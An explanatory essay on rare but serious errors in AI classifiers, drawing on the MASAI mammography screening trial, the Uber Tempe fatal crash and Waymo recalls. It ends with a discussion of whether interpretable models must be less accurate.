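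Suppose that a lower threshold would find four more cancers and cause 300 more false alarms, or 75 false alarms per extra cancer. Lowering the threshold would reduce the net benefit if a missed cancer is considered 50 times as bad as a false alarm, but increase it if a missed cancer is considered 100 times as bad. AUC and accuracy cannot determine whether the change is worthwhile, because neither takes account of how bad each error is.

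Net benefit counts an overdiagnosed cancer as a full success. If six of the 64 cancers would never have caused harm, the benefit falls from 61 cancers per 10,000 women to 55, and falls further once the harm from unneeded treatment is included.

### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on how AI changes these errors in practice comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in southwest Sweden. Of the 106,106 women who came for screening between April 2021 and December 2022, 172 declined to take part. Researchers randomly assigned the rest to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with Transpara, a commercial deep learning system.

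*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10, with the scale set so that about a tenth of examinations would get each score. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they could also switch on marks around suspicious areas after first reading the images without them. The system labelled about the top 1% of examinations as extra-high risk. The radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them.

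*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Lancet*, January 2026) reported the main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. The table combines the results from both papers.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
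| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. The ratio of the rates is 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to check that the new procedure was not worse by more than a set margin, here 20%. The upper limit of 1.18 is just inside that margin, so radiologists did 44% less reading without a rise of 20% or more in interval cancers.

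The trial didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. Press reports of a "12% reduction" are based on the ratio of 0.88 but omit its confidence interval, which includes both a 35% fall and an 18% rise. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives an absolute decrease of 0.21 per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from a decrease of 0.70 to an increase of 0.28. An expert panel's paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly calls the reduction nonsignificant.

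Kristina Lång, who led the trial, made a stronger claim, telling ThePrint that earlier detection with AI "leads to fewer aggressive or advanced cancers diagnosed in between screenings". With AI, 75 interval cancers were invasive and 38 were larger than 20 mm, compared with 89 and 48 without it. The biggest difference was in the molecular types with a poorer outlook, with 43 cases with AI and 59 without. But even for these, a rough 95% interval for the ratio, calculated from the counts, runs from 0.49 to 1.08, which includes 1 (no difference). Gommers and colleagues present all three comparisons as descriptive only.

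Most of the statistically significant rise in sensitivity (p = 0.031) comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening, so it doesn't mean that AI prevented a similar share of interval cancers. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those and the interval cancers. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

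Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers at the start, yet by the end of follow-up, doctors had diagnosed about 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Apart from chance, some of the 65 extra diagnoses may be cancers that the other group still has and that the next screen will find at a later stage, so finding them earlier would be a real benefit. Others may be cancers that would never have caused harm, in which case diagnosing them would itself harm patients. Results from later screening rounds would help to distinguish these explanations.

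Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not yet spread beyond where they began. Hernström and colleagues stress that AI found no more of the lowest-grade in situ cancers of the milk ducts (three in each group), which are the most likely to be overdiagnosed. However, 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade. Overdiagnosis is therefore unlikely to account for the whole increase, but the trial can't rule out that it accounts for part of it.

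If a missed cancer counts as 50 times as bad as a needless recall, the net benefit at screening was 6.1 per 1,000 women with AI and 4.7 without it. The difference hardly depends on this ratio, because both groups had almost the same number of needless recalls. It depends much more on how many of the 76 extra cancers were worth finding.

The trial's setting also limits how widely its result applies. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women*, the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, with fairly experienced radiologists. The researchers had no data on ethnicity. Swedish radiologists recall few women, about 2% in this trial. In a Spanish study that Hernström and colleagues cite, the recall rate was above 6% with or without AI. Mirai's results differed between hospitals, so a clinic with other machines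 has reason to test the trial's AI system on its own patients before using it.

### PRAIM and the trials of late 2026

PRAIM was a study of AI in everyday use across Germany's screening programme. According to the European panel's summary, detection was about 18% higher with AI, and the share of recalled women who had cancer was 20% higher in relative terms. The agreement with MASAI is useful because the programme and its radiologists were different. But PRAIM wasn't randomised, so the women whose mammograms were read with AI may have differed from the others. The higher detection also raises the same question about overdiagnosis.

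ScreenTrustMRI, a Swedish trial published in the *Lancet* in late 2026, started from mammograms that had passed the usual check. La Nación's *Cáncer de mama* reports that two radiologists had independently judged all 59,810 women's mammograms negative. A research model called AISmartDensity then scored the images for tissue density, how easily the tissue could hide a tumour, and subtle signs of risk. It rated 4,555 women (7.6%) as high-risk. Of these, 1,315 joined the randomised part of the trial, and about half of them were offered an MRI scan, which can show tumours that a mammogram misses.

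The researchers counted late detections over 27 months, defined as interval cancers, invasive tumours larger than 15 mm and cancers that had reached the lymph nodes. UA.News' *Sweden* reports 5 per 1,000 women offered MRI and 26 per 1,000 women not offered it. With about 650 women in each group, that is roughly 3 women against 17. The difference is too large to put down to chance, but the size of the effect is uncertain because there were so few cases. The researchers want longer follow-up before drawing conclusions about deaths or cost-effectiveness. AISmartDensity is not authorised for clinical use.

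Among the women whom the model rated as low-risk, just under 3 per 1,000 had a late detection. That is about a ninth of the rate in the high-risk group without MRI, but the low-risk group was twelve times as large. If the trial participants were typical of all high-risk women, then without MRI there would have been about 120 late detections in the high-risk group and about 160, more than half of the total, in the low-risk group.

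In November 2026, the National Health Service in England began inviting women to a larger trial, EDITH. NHS England expects nearly 700,000 women to take part over three years at 30 sites, according to *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. The ISRCTN trial registry lists three groups, one with the usual two readers and two with AI assistance, and says the trial assigns whole clinic days, rather than individual women, to a group. A specialist will still look at every scan. Each centre will use one AI tool, chosen at random from those approved, so EDITH can show whether the results depend on the tool, which MASAI could not.

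### Which cancers does the AI miss?

AI misses some cancers that radiologists see. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of Transpara on past mammograms from Norway. The older version, which MASAI used, gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening without its help, and a lower score to the other 12.9%. It gave a 10 to only 45.0% of the interval cancers, which the radiologists had not caught.

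The newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening but to 44.5% of the interval cancers. The update improved performance on cancers that people already found and left it unchanged on the ones they missed. A developer who tested both versions only on cancers found at screening would have seen a clear improvement.

These scores are ranks and give little information about how sure the system was in a particular case. A score below 10 means only that the examination wasn't in roughly the top tenth. Even a score of 10 is weak evidence of cancer. In MASAI, 3,800 women had this score, and screening found 338 cancers in the whole AI group, so at least 91% of those 3,800 women had no cancer that the radiologists could confirm.

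This makes it hard to judge how many interval cancers AI could have caught. In the studies that the UCLA review covers, AI flagged from 5% to 78% of them on the earlier mammogram. The range reflects differences in the systems and in what the researchers counted. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) examined 429 interval cancers. Two radiologists re-examined each earlier mammogram, decided whether it had shown the cancer clearly, faintly or not at all, and checked whether the AI had marked the right place. Without the last check, a high score caused by a harmless spot elsewhere in the breast would count as a success.

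Even a correct high score may not help if the radiologist sees nothing wrong. In one study in the UCLA review, 39.4% of women who later had an interval cancer had received the highest risk score on their last mammogram, and 23.1% had received it three screening rounds before diagnosis. According to Green Prophet, it isn't clear what a doctor should do about such a score when the image looks normal. ScreenTrustMRI tested one option, a different kind of scan.

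There is less evidence on individual types of cancer. Invasive lobular cancer, which often looks subtle on a mammogram, was the only major type that radiologists in MASAI found less often with AI (31 cases, against 40 without it). This difference could be due to chance, because the interval for the ratio runs from 0.48 to 1.23, which includes 1. Hernström and colleagues note that the Spanish study also found fewer lobular cancers with AI, again in small numbers, but that a retrospective study didn't find lower AI scores for them. Among women with extremely dense breasts, whose tumours are harder to see, sensitivity in MASAI was 71.1% with AI and 60% without it (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026).

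The harm from a wrongly low AI score depends on whether a radiologist still reads the image. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss a Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations with three-dimensional mammography. Under the study's proposal, AI would read first and radiologists would see only the examinations with high scores. On past data, this would have reduced the radiologists' reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers they had found at screening. In MASAI, by contrast, at least one radiologist read every mammogram and could still catch a cancer with a low score, unless the score made the reader less attentive, which is a known risk with such systems.

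### From the trial average to one missed cancer

If the share of cancers with low scores was the same in MASAI as in the Norwegian data, roughly 90 of the 420 cancers in the AI group were among the 48,875 women with scores of 1 to 9. That is about one woman in 550, or 0.18%, far below the 2% threshold derived above. If the AI had decided alone, clearing all these women would have minimised the expected loss across the population, but it would have missed about 90 cancers, with potentially disastrous results for the women affected.

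The trial also can't show which women were better or worse off with AI. Each mammogram went through only one of the two procedures, so the results give only the difference between the totals, about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 with two radiologists. If two radiologists had read the AI group's mammograms, they might have missed the same 82 cancers and 11 more, or they might have caught 30 of the 82 and missed 41 others. In the second case, 30 women would have had an interval cancer because of the new procedure, but the published rates would be the same in both cases.

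Researchers can get closer to an answer by applying both procedures to the same mammograms and listing the cancers that only one of them flags. Hernström and colleagues cite two studies with this paired design, from Sweden and Hungary, in which adding AI increased detection by 4% to 5%. That is much less than the 29% increase in MASAI, possibly because the software and the way radiologists used it differed.

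Transpara's source code is not public, and the radiologists in MASAI saw a score and marks on the image but not how the system had arrived at them. The trial is good evidence that this black box, combined with at least one radiologist, is not worse than two radiologists by more than the margin the researchers set. The trial did not test an interpretable model, so it does not show whether one would have found as many cancers.

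## How do rare errors matter in transport?

In the MASAI trial, a radiologist looked at every mammogram before anyone acted on the classifier's score. A self-driving car brakes or steers within seconds based on its classifiers' output, usually without a person checking it first. Serious errors are rare here too, but one can kill someone before anyone notices the error.

### From a wrong label to a collision

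Driving software typically works in stages. Sensors detect an object, and a classifier labels it, for example as a vehicle or a pedestrian. The software then tracks the object by linking its successive positions, predicts where it will go next, and uses that prediction to plan the car's speed and steering.

The classifier's label matters because the software uses it to predict where an object will go. A car in a traffic lane will probably continue along the lane, while a pedestrian in the same place is probably crossing it. If the classifier labels a pedestrian as a vehicle, the self-driving car may hit her even if every later stage works as designed. Other mistakes, such as labelling a van as a truck, are harmless because they hardly change the predicted path. A classifier's error rate is therefore a poor measure of danger unless we also know what the later stages do with each wrong label.

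### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the investigation report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, reconstructs the crash from the car's records. The car had eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and its automated driving system reported no sensor failures. The system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead and the car was travelling at 44 mph.

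| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
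| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Whenever her label changed, it discarded her earlier positions. A single position gives no speed or direction, so the software usually treated her as stationary after a change. If the label then stayed the same, the software predicted her path from her few recent positions and the usual goal of an object with that label. Vehicles and bicycles normally travel along their lane, so it predicted that she would too, although she was walking across the road the whole time.

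If the system had kept the pedestrian's earlier positions, it would have had evidence of her sideways movement however it classified her, although the goal it assumed for her might still have distorted its prediction. Uber's design also did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

The lost seconds were enough to stop the car. At a speed v and a constant braking rate a, a car stops in a distance of

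v² / (2a).

Uber's software limited braking to 7 m/s². At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away and moving at 20 m/s, so it needed 20² / (2 × 7), or about 29 metres, to stop. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up, which raises the stopping distance to about 42 metres, so the car still had room to stop. When the software first predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 metres remained, and the car could no longer stop within those limits.

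Even then the car did not brake, because Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking out of concern about false alarms. The operator got no warning during the delay. When it ended, the car could not avoid the collision within its braking limits. In that situation, the system was designed to sound an alert and slow down gradually, not to brake fully to soften the impact. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

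The delay was meant to address the same problem as the choice of threshold in screening, but a car's software has to check for danger many times a second. If it made ten independent checks per second and gave a false alarm on one in 10,000, the car would brake hard for no reason three or four times an hour, and the car behind might hit it.

The operator was supposed to catch such errors. According to records, her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators. According to Fortune (2019), Uber had cut the number of operators in each car to one less than five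 months before the crash.

Volvo, which made the car, had fitted its own emergency braking system, but it was off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

Uber's test cars had driven this 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times before the crash, or roughly 560,000 miles. Those uneventful trips were weak evidence of how the cars would handle a situation that the route rarely produced. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. According to Fortune, the company told the NTSB that the new version would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. That is the company's claim about a case its engineers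 had already studied, so it gives little indication of how the software would handle an unfamiliar one.

### Recalls in 2025 and 2026

More recent failures have occurred at other stages. In December 2025 Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, filed a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some of its cars slowed or stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended.

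Waymo's cars had a feature that stopped them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 introduced a fault by changing how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car was in a bus's way and moved the car on. The fault was in all 3,067 vehicles that could drive without a person, and Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November 2025. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, but a letter from Austin's school district, quoted by Government Technology, describes a car that passed a bus while a student was still in the road.

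The violations continued after the fix. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers made the same error.

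In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the fix was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had reported the fix complete. Waymo said it had improved the cars' behaviour and received no citations since March.

Later that month the company filed two more recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One was for cars entering closed freeway lanes. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports that this happened 11 times between 1 October and 9 November, including three times after Waymo had restricted where its cars could drive. Nobody was hurt, but California barred the cars from its freeways. Waymo then suspended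 freeway driving across the country and was still working on a permanent fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

The other recall followed a collision in May. A Waymo car recognised a police officer's signal to stop, and it stopped. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from view, and the car moved off without permission and collided with another vehicle. Tiền Phong reports that the software did not reliably retain a command once the person giving it was out of view. As in Tempe, the software received the information it needed but did not retain it. Waymo completed an update on 6 November.

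A better classifier would not have prevented all of these failures. In April 2026, a Waymo car detected deep floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed, but kept going. The resulting recall covered 3,791 vehicles (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). As a temporary remedy, Waymo kept its cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high.

### The average record

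Over the same period, Waymo's cars had far fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. The company's safety page covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Waymo gives these rates per million miles:

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
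| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The bottom row corresponds to about three Waymo crashes, whereas human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Because there were so few crashes, the 95% confidence interval for Waymo's count is wide, from about 0.6 to 8.8, and the true reduction could be as low as 85%. Even that reduction is too large to be explained by chance.

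Waymo produced the comparison using methods from a peer-reviewed paper by its own researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). The human rates come from police reports, and Waymo raised the injury rate to account for unreported crashes. It also adjusted the rates to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the table does not show how the cars compare with a sober, attentive driver. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where the closed-lane failures happened.

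The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American road safety organisation, published its own comparison, using data from 2021 to 2024, in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It found 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes, over about 50 million driverless miles. The result for police-reportable crashes ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers had to judge from each crash's description whether a person would have reported it.

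This agreement strengthens the case that the reduction is real, but the two studies are not fully independent, because both rely on the mileage Waymo discloses and the crash reports it must file. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. The Waymo results are therefore not evidence about driverless cars in general.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that when Waymo announced the school bus recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers. The low crash rate and the fault can both be real, because the violations named in the recall put children at risk but caused no collisions, so they don't appear in the crash rates.

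### Why miles alone cannot establish safety

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. By the rule of three, with miles in place of test cases, the cars would have to travel 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death to show this with 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

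The figure applies only to a record without deaths. The same standard requires about 435 million miles if there is one death and about 580 million if there are two. Estimating a death rate of this size to within 20% would require a fleet to drive 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises such calculations for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. This doesn't affect the 275 million figure, because the rule of three doesn't use the normal distribution. It also matters little for the 8.8 billion figure, because the normal approximation works well for 96 deaths.

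Waymo's fleet has now driven about this far. It had passed 220 million miles by the end of March 2026, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), and it added about 50 million in the next three months. At that pace it would have reached 275 million in July. Waymo still considers its mileage too low for a statistical comparison of fatal crashes and does not report them as a separate category. The national death rate is also a doubtful standard for these cars, because it includes deaths involving motorcycles, lorries and high-speed roads. If the human death rate used for comparison were lower, the required distance would be longer.

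Software updates can also introduce new faults. The August 2025 release did, so the miles driven before it could not have revealed the problem. The fix came eleven weeks later. Even at its mid-2026 pace, the fleet would drive only about 43 million miles in that time. With no deaths, that mileage would show only that the death rate was below about 7 per 100 million miles, more than six times the human rate.

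The rate of failure in a specific situation should also be measured per encounter, not per mile. To show that a car wrongly passes fewer than 1% of stopped school buses, a developer needs about 300 independent encounters with stopped buses and no violations. Miles driven on empty roads add no evidence about that rate. Developers can simulate more encounters. In one test, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. But those crashes came from human errors, so reconstructing them could not test for a mistake that human drivers don't make, such as moving off because the car seems to be blocking a school bus.

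### How this differs from screening

Driving often leaves less time to correct an error than cancer screening does. A radiologist can compare a doubtful mammogram with earlier ones, and a clinic can call the woman back for a biopsy. Even a missed cancer may be treatable when it causes symptoms months later. In the Tempe crash, 1.2 seconds passed between the first correct warning and the impact. A driverless car also usually has no equivalent of a second radiologist. It can ask a remote assistant for help when it has time to stop and wait, but not when someone steps into the road.

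All the cars in a fleet may also have the same fault. A software release can cause 3,067 cars to start passing school buses, whereas 3,000 human drivers would not all start doing so in the same month. Hospitals that use the same AI system also share its faults, although their radiologists don't all make the same mistakes. A shared fault can be easier to correct. Waymo updated every car in under two weeks, faster than anyone could retrain 3,000 human drivers.

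Unlike women deciding whether to attend screening, pedestrians can't choose whether these cars drive on their streets. They may still benefit, since Waymo counts seven injury crashes with pedestrians where human drivers would have had 93. But a fault could put children near school buses at higher risk even while pedestrians as a whole are safer.

### What explanations can do

An explanation is almost useless to a person during an emergency. Nobody could have read a heatmap and taken over the steering in the last second before the Tempe crash. The rapid label changes were a warning sign, but only software could have responded in time, for example by slowing the car whenever an object's label kept changing.

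After a crash, records of what the software did are valuable. Uber gave the NTSB the car's data and a playback of its sensor readings, which investigators used to list each label, prediction and planned action. This was possible because the system had separate stages with outputs that people could read. A single network that turned camera images directly into steering commands might not leave the records needed to make such a list.

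The records did not show how the classifier worked internally, so they could not explain why it mistook a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle. They did show that the software discarded her tracking history and delayed braking, and Uber's engineers could change the rules behind both without understanding the classifier's mistake. For this crash, a faithful log of the whole system was probably more useful than a post-hoc explanation of one label would have been.

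Finding one cause does not rule out others. Waymo's engineers traced the first school bus violations to a software change and corrected it, but cars kept passing buses. The NTSB's account of the January case points to a different immediate cause, the remote assistant's wrong answer. NHTSA is investigating what caused the rest.

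## Must an interpretable model be less accurate?

Uber's engineers could have followed how the classifier in the Tempe crash reached its labels only if it had been interpretable, and many people expect interpretable classifiers to make more errors. One argument for this expectation relies only on logic.

### The subset argument

A developer who insists on an interpretable model has fewer models to choose from. Let F₂ be all the models the developer could use, F₁ the interpretable ones among them, and L(f) the share of the whole population that a model f misclassifies. Because F₁ is part of F₂,

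(lowest L in F₂) ≤ (lowest L in F₁).

Interpretable models are a subset of all models, so the best interpretable model can't be more accurate than the best model overall. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) describes this as a fundamental drawback of interpretable models. They are less "expressive", because more flexible models can approximate everything they can and more.

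The most accurate interpretable model can't be more accurate than the most accurate model of any kind, but the two can be equally accurate. If the best model overall is a short score, requiring interpretability doesn't reduce accuracy. A developer could identify the best model of either kind only with data on the whole population, but a hospital has to use whatever model its training method picks using a limited number of past cases.

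### What limited data changes

*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026) splits a trained model's error into two parts. The approximation error is the error of the best model in the class. The estimation error is how much worse the trained model is than that best model, because there were too few data to identify it. The sum of the two parts, minus the irreducible error, is the excess error, which a better model could avoid.

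Suppose that a simple class and a flexible class have these errors, in percentage points:

| | Approximation | Estimation | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple class | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Flexible class | 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Simple class, 100 times the data | 2 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Flexible class, 100 times the data | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

With the original data, the simple class is half a point more accurate, even though its best model is 1.5 points less accurate than the best flexible one. If estimation error falls with the square root of the sample size, 100 times the data would cut that error to a tenth, and the flexible class would be 1.3 points more accurate. The two classes are equally accurate when 2 + 1/√k = 0.5 + 3/√k, where k is the multiple of the original data. This gives k = 16/9, so the simple class's advantage would disappear with only about 1.8 times the hospital's original data.

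The square root comes from a mathematical limit on estimation error. For a class with VC dimension d and a training set of m cases, the estimation error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than a constant times

√((d − log δ) / m).

The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of cases that the class can label in every possible way. It is three for straight lines on a chart of two inputs. A class with a higher VC dimension can fit more chance patterns. If we ignore the δ term, multiplying the VC dimension by nine triples the limit, which matches the ratio of 3 to 1 in the example. But the limit holds even for the worst possible population, so the real estimation error may be much smaller.

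The limit also depends on the size and flexibility of the class, not on whether anyone can understand the models in it. Sterkenburg notes that a class of a few very complicated functions has a low VC dimension, while the class of sine waves with one adjustable parameter has an infinite VC dimension. A hospital choosing between three already trained deep networks therefore faces little estimation error, even though it can't interpret any of them.

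Deep learning fits this theory poorly, because developers start from very large classes. During training, they often add a penalty for complexity, called regularisation, which pushes a flexible method towards simpler functions when the data can't support more complex ones. With a well-chosen penalty, the flexible class in the example might lose by less than half a point, or not at all. Sterkenburg also points out that the theory limits only the estimation error. Whether a simple class contains a good model depends on the problem.

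### When a good simple model is likely to exist

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, looked for conditions under which a simple class does contain a good model. They started from the Rashomon set, the near-equal models in a class F:

R(F, θ) = {f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ}.

Here L̂ is the error on the training data, f̂ is the model with the lowest such error, and θ is the margin. If the best model misclassifies 10% of cases and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model that misclassifies at most 11%. The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of the model class in the set. The *true* Rashomon set uses the error on the whole population instead, so nobody can measure it directly.

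The basic idea is that a large set of good models probably includes a simple one. Suppose that a fraction r of the models in F₂ are good and that F₁ consists of k models drawn from F₂ at random. The probability that F₁ contains no good model is about

(1 − r)ᵏ.

If r is 1% and k is 500, the probability of finding no good model is 0.7%, so a developer could search the 500 simple models and expect to find one about as good as the best of F₂. If r is 0.1%, the probability rises to 61%.

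Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that simple models are not a random sample of all models, so they proved another theorem with more realistic assumptions. They assume that every good complex model has a simple model within a certain distance of it, and that the loss (the measure of error) is smooth, so that similar models have similar losses. Under these assumptions, the Rashomon set contains at least as many simple models as there are separate balls of a given size that fit inside it.

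The result depends largely on the first assumption. If every good complex model had a simple model extremely close to it, a good simple model would exist however small the Rashomon set was. A large set helps because the nearest simple model can be further away and still be good. The second assumption rules out using a plain count of errors to measure performance, since a tiny change in a score can move a patient across the threshold. Semenova and colleagues say that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice.

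They also tested five methods, ranging from logistic regression to random forests, on 38 public data sets. They estimated the Rashomon ratio by sampling decision trees with seven levels of questions. Where the ratio was largest, all five methods performed within about five percentage points of one another, and the simple ones also did well on new data.

However, the "large" ratios were only about 10⁻³⁷%. By the rule of three, a random sample would need about 3 × 10³⁹ models for a 95% chance of including a good one, but with 20 yes-or-no inputs there are fewer than 10¹² trees with three levels of questions. The random-sample argument therefore can't explain why simple models did well on these data, and short trees must be good far more often than random seven-level trees.

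The margin also matters. The experiments used a θ of five percentage points, but in the screening example even a one-point margin would admit the model that clears every woman, because its error is only 0.8%. For a rare condition, a developer would have to define the set with a measure such as net benefit, or useless models would count as "nearly as good".

### Why noise favours simple models

In a later paper, *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) attribute the large Rashomon sets of many data sets to noise, the randomness in outcomes that makes some errors irreducible. For example, whether a released prisoner is arrested again may depend on whether he finds a job.

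A little arithmetic shows why noise might matter. Suppose that chance reverses a share ρ of the outcomes. A model that would otherwise misclassify a share e then misclassifies

e(1 − ρ) + (1 − e)ρ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e.

If 20% of the labels are flipped at random, a black box's error rate rises from 10% to 26%, and a simple model's rises from 13% to 27.8%. The gap shrinks from 3 points to 1.8, so more models fall within any fixed margin of the best. The error rates also become harder to measure precisely. With 1,000 test cases, the standard error of the black box's error rate rises from 0.9 to 1.4 points.

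Semenova and colleagues set out four steps from noise to simpler models, with different kinds of support:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Noise makes a model's loss more variable | Proof for several kinds of noise |
| More variable losses widen the gap between training and test results | Proof that an upper limit on the gap rises, not the gap itself |
| Analysts respond by choosing a simpler class | Simulation on four data sets, in which the best depth for a tree fell as noise increased |
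| Simpler classes have higher Rashomon ratios | Proof for decision trees under added assumptions; measurements on 19 data sets |

They also proved a direct link between noise and larger sets of good models for ridge regression, a kind of linear model, with noise in the inputs instead of the outcomes. When they added noise to the labels of 12 data sets, the number of good trees rose on average. They list as a limitation that the link is supported more by experiments than by proofs.

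A high ratio in a simple class shows only that many of its models perform nearly as well as the best simple model, not how that model compares with a black box. That comparison comes at the third step, where the analyst moves to the simpler class because it did better on held-out data. The analyst would have had no reason to move if the black box had done better.

### Rudin's claim and its limits

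Rudin called it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. In 2018 she also wrote, more narrowly, that complex and simple classifiers often show no significant difference in performance on well-prepared structured data with meaningful features, such as age or number of arrests.

By 2025 Rudin was making a stronger claim, that a large Rashomon set and a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability generally can't occur together, and that very sparse models perform about as well as black boxes on most tabular datasets with noisy outcomes. The theorems support this only under their assumptions, including one she states herself, that simple functions must be able to represent the complex ones well enough.

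The claim also depends on what counts as simple. Rudin includes generalised additive models (GAMs), which fit a separate curve for each input and add the results. A GAM can show the risk of arrest falling with age and then levelling off, which a straight line can't do. Including GAMs makes F₁ larger and reduces its approximation error. But a judge would find it harder to check 30 curves than a five-line score, so someone who counts only such scores as simple may still face a trade-off.

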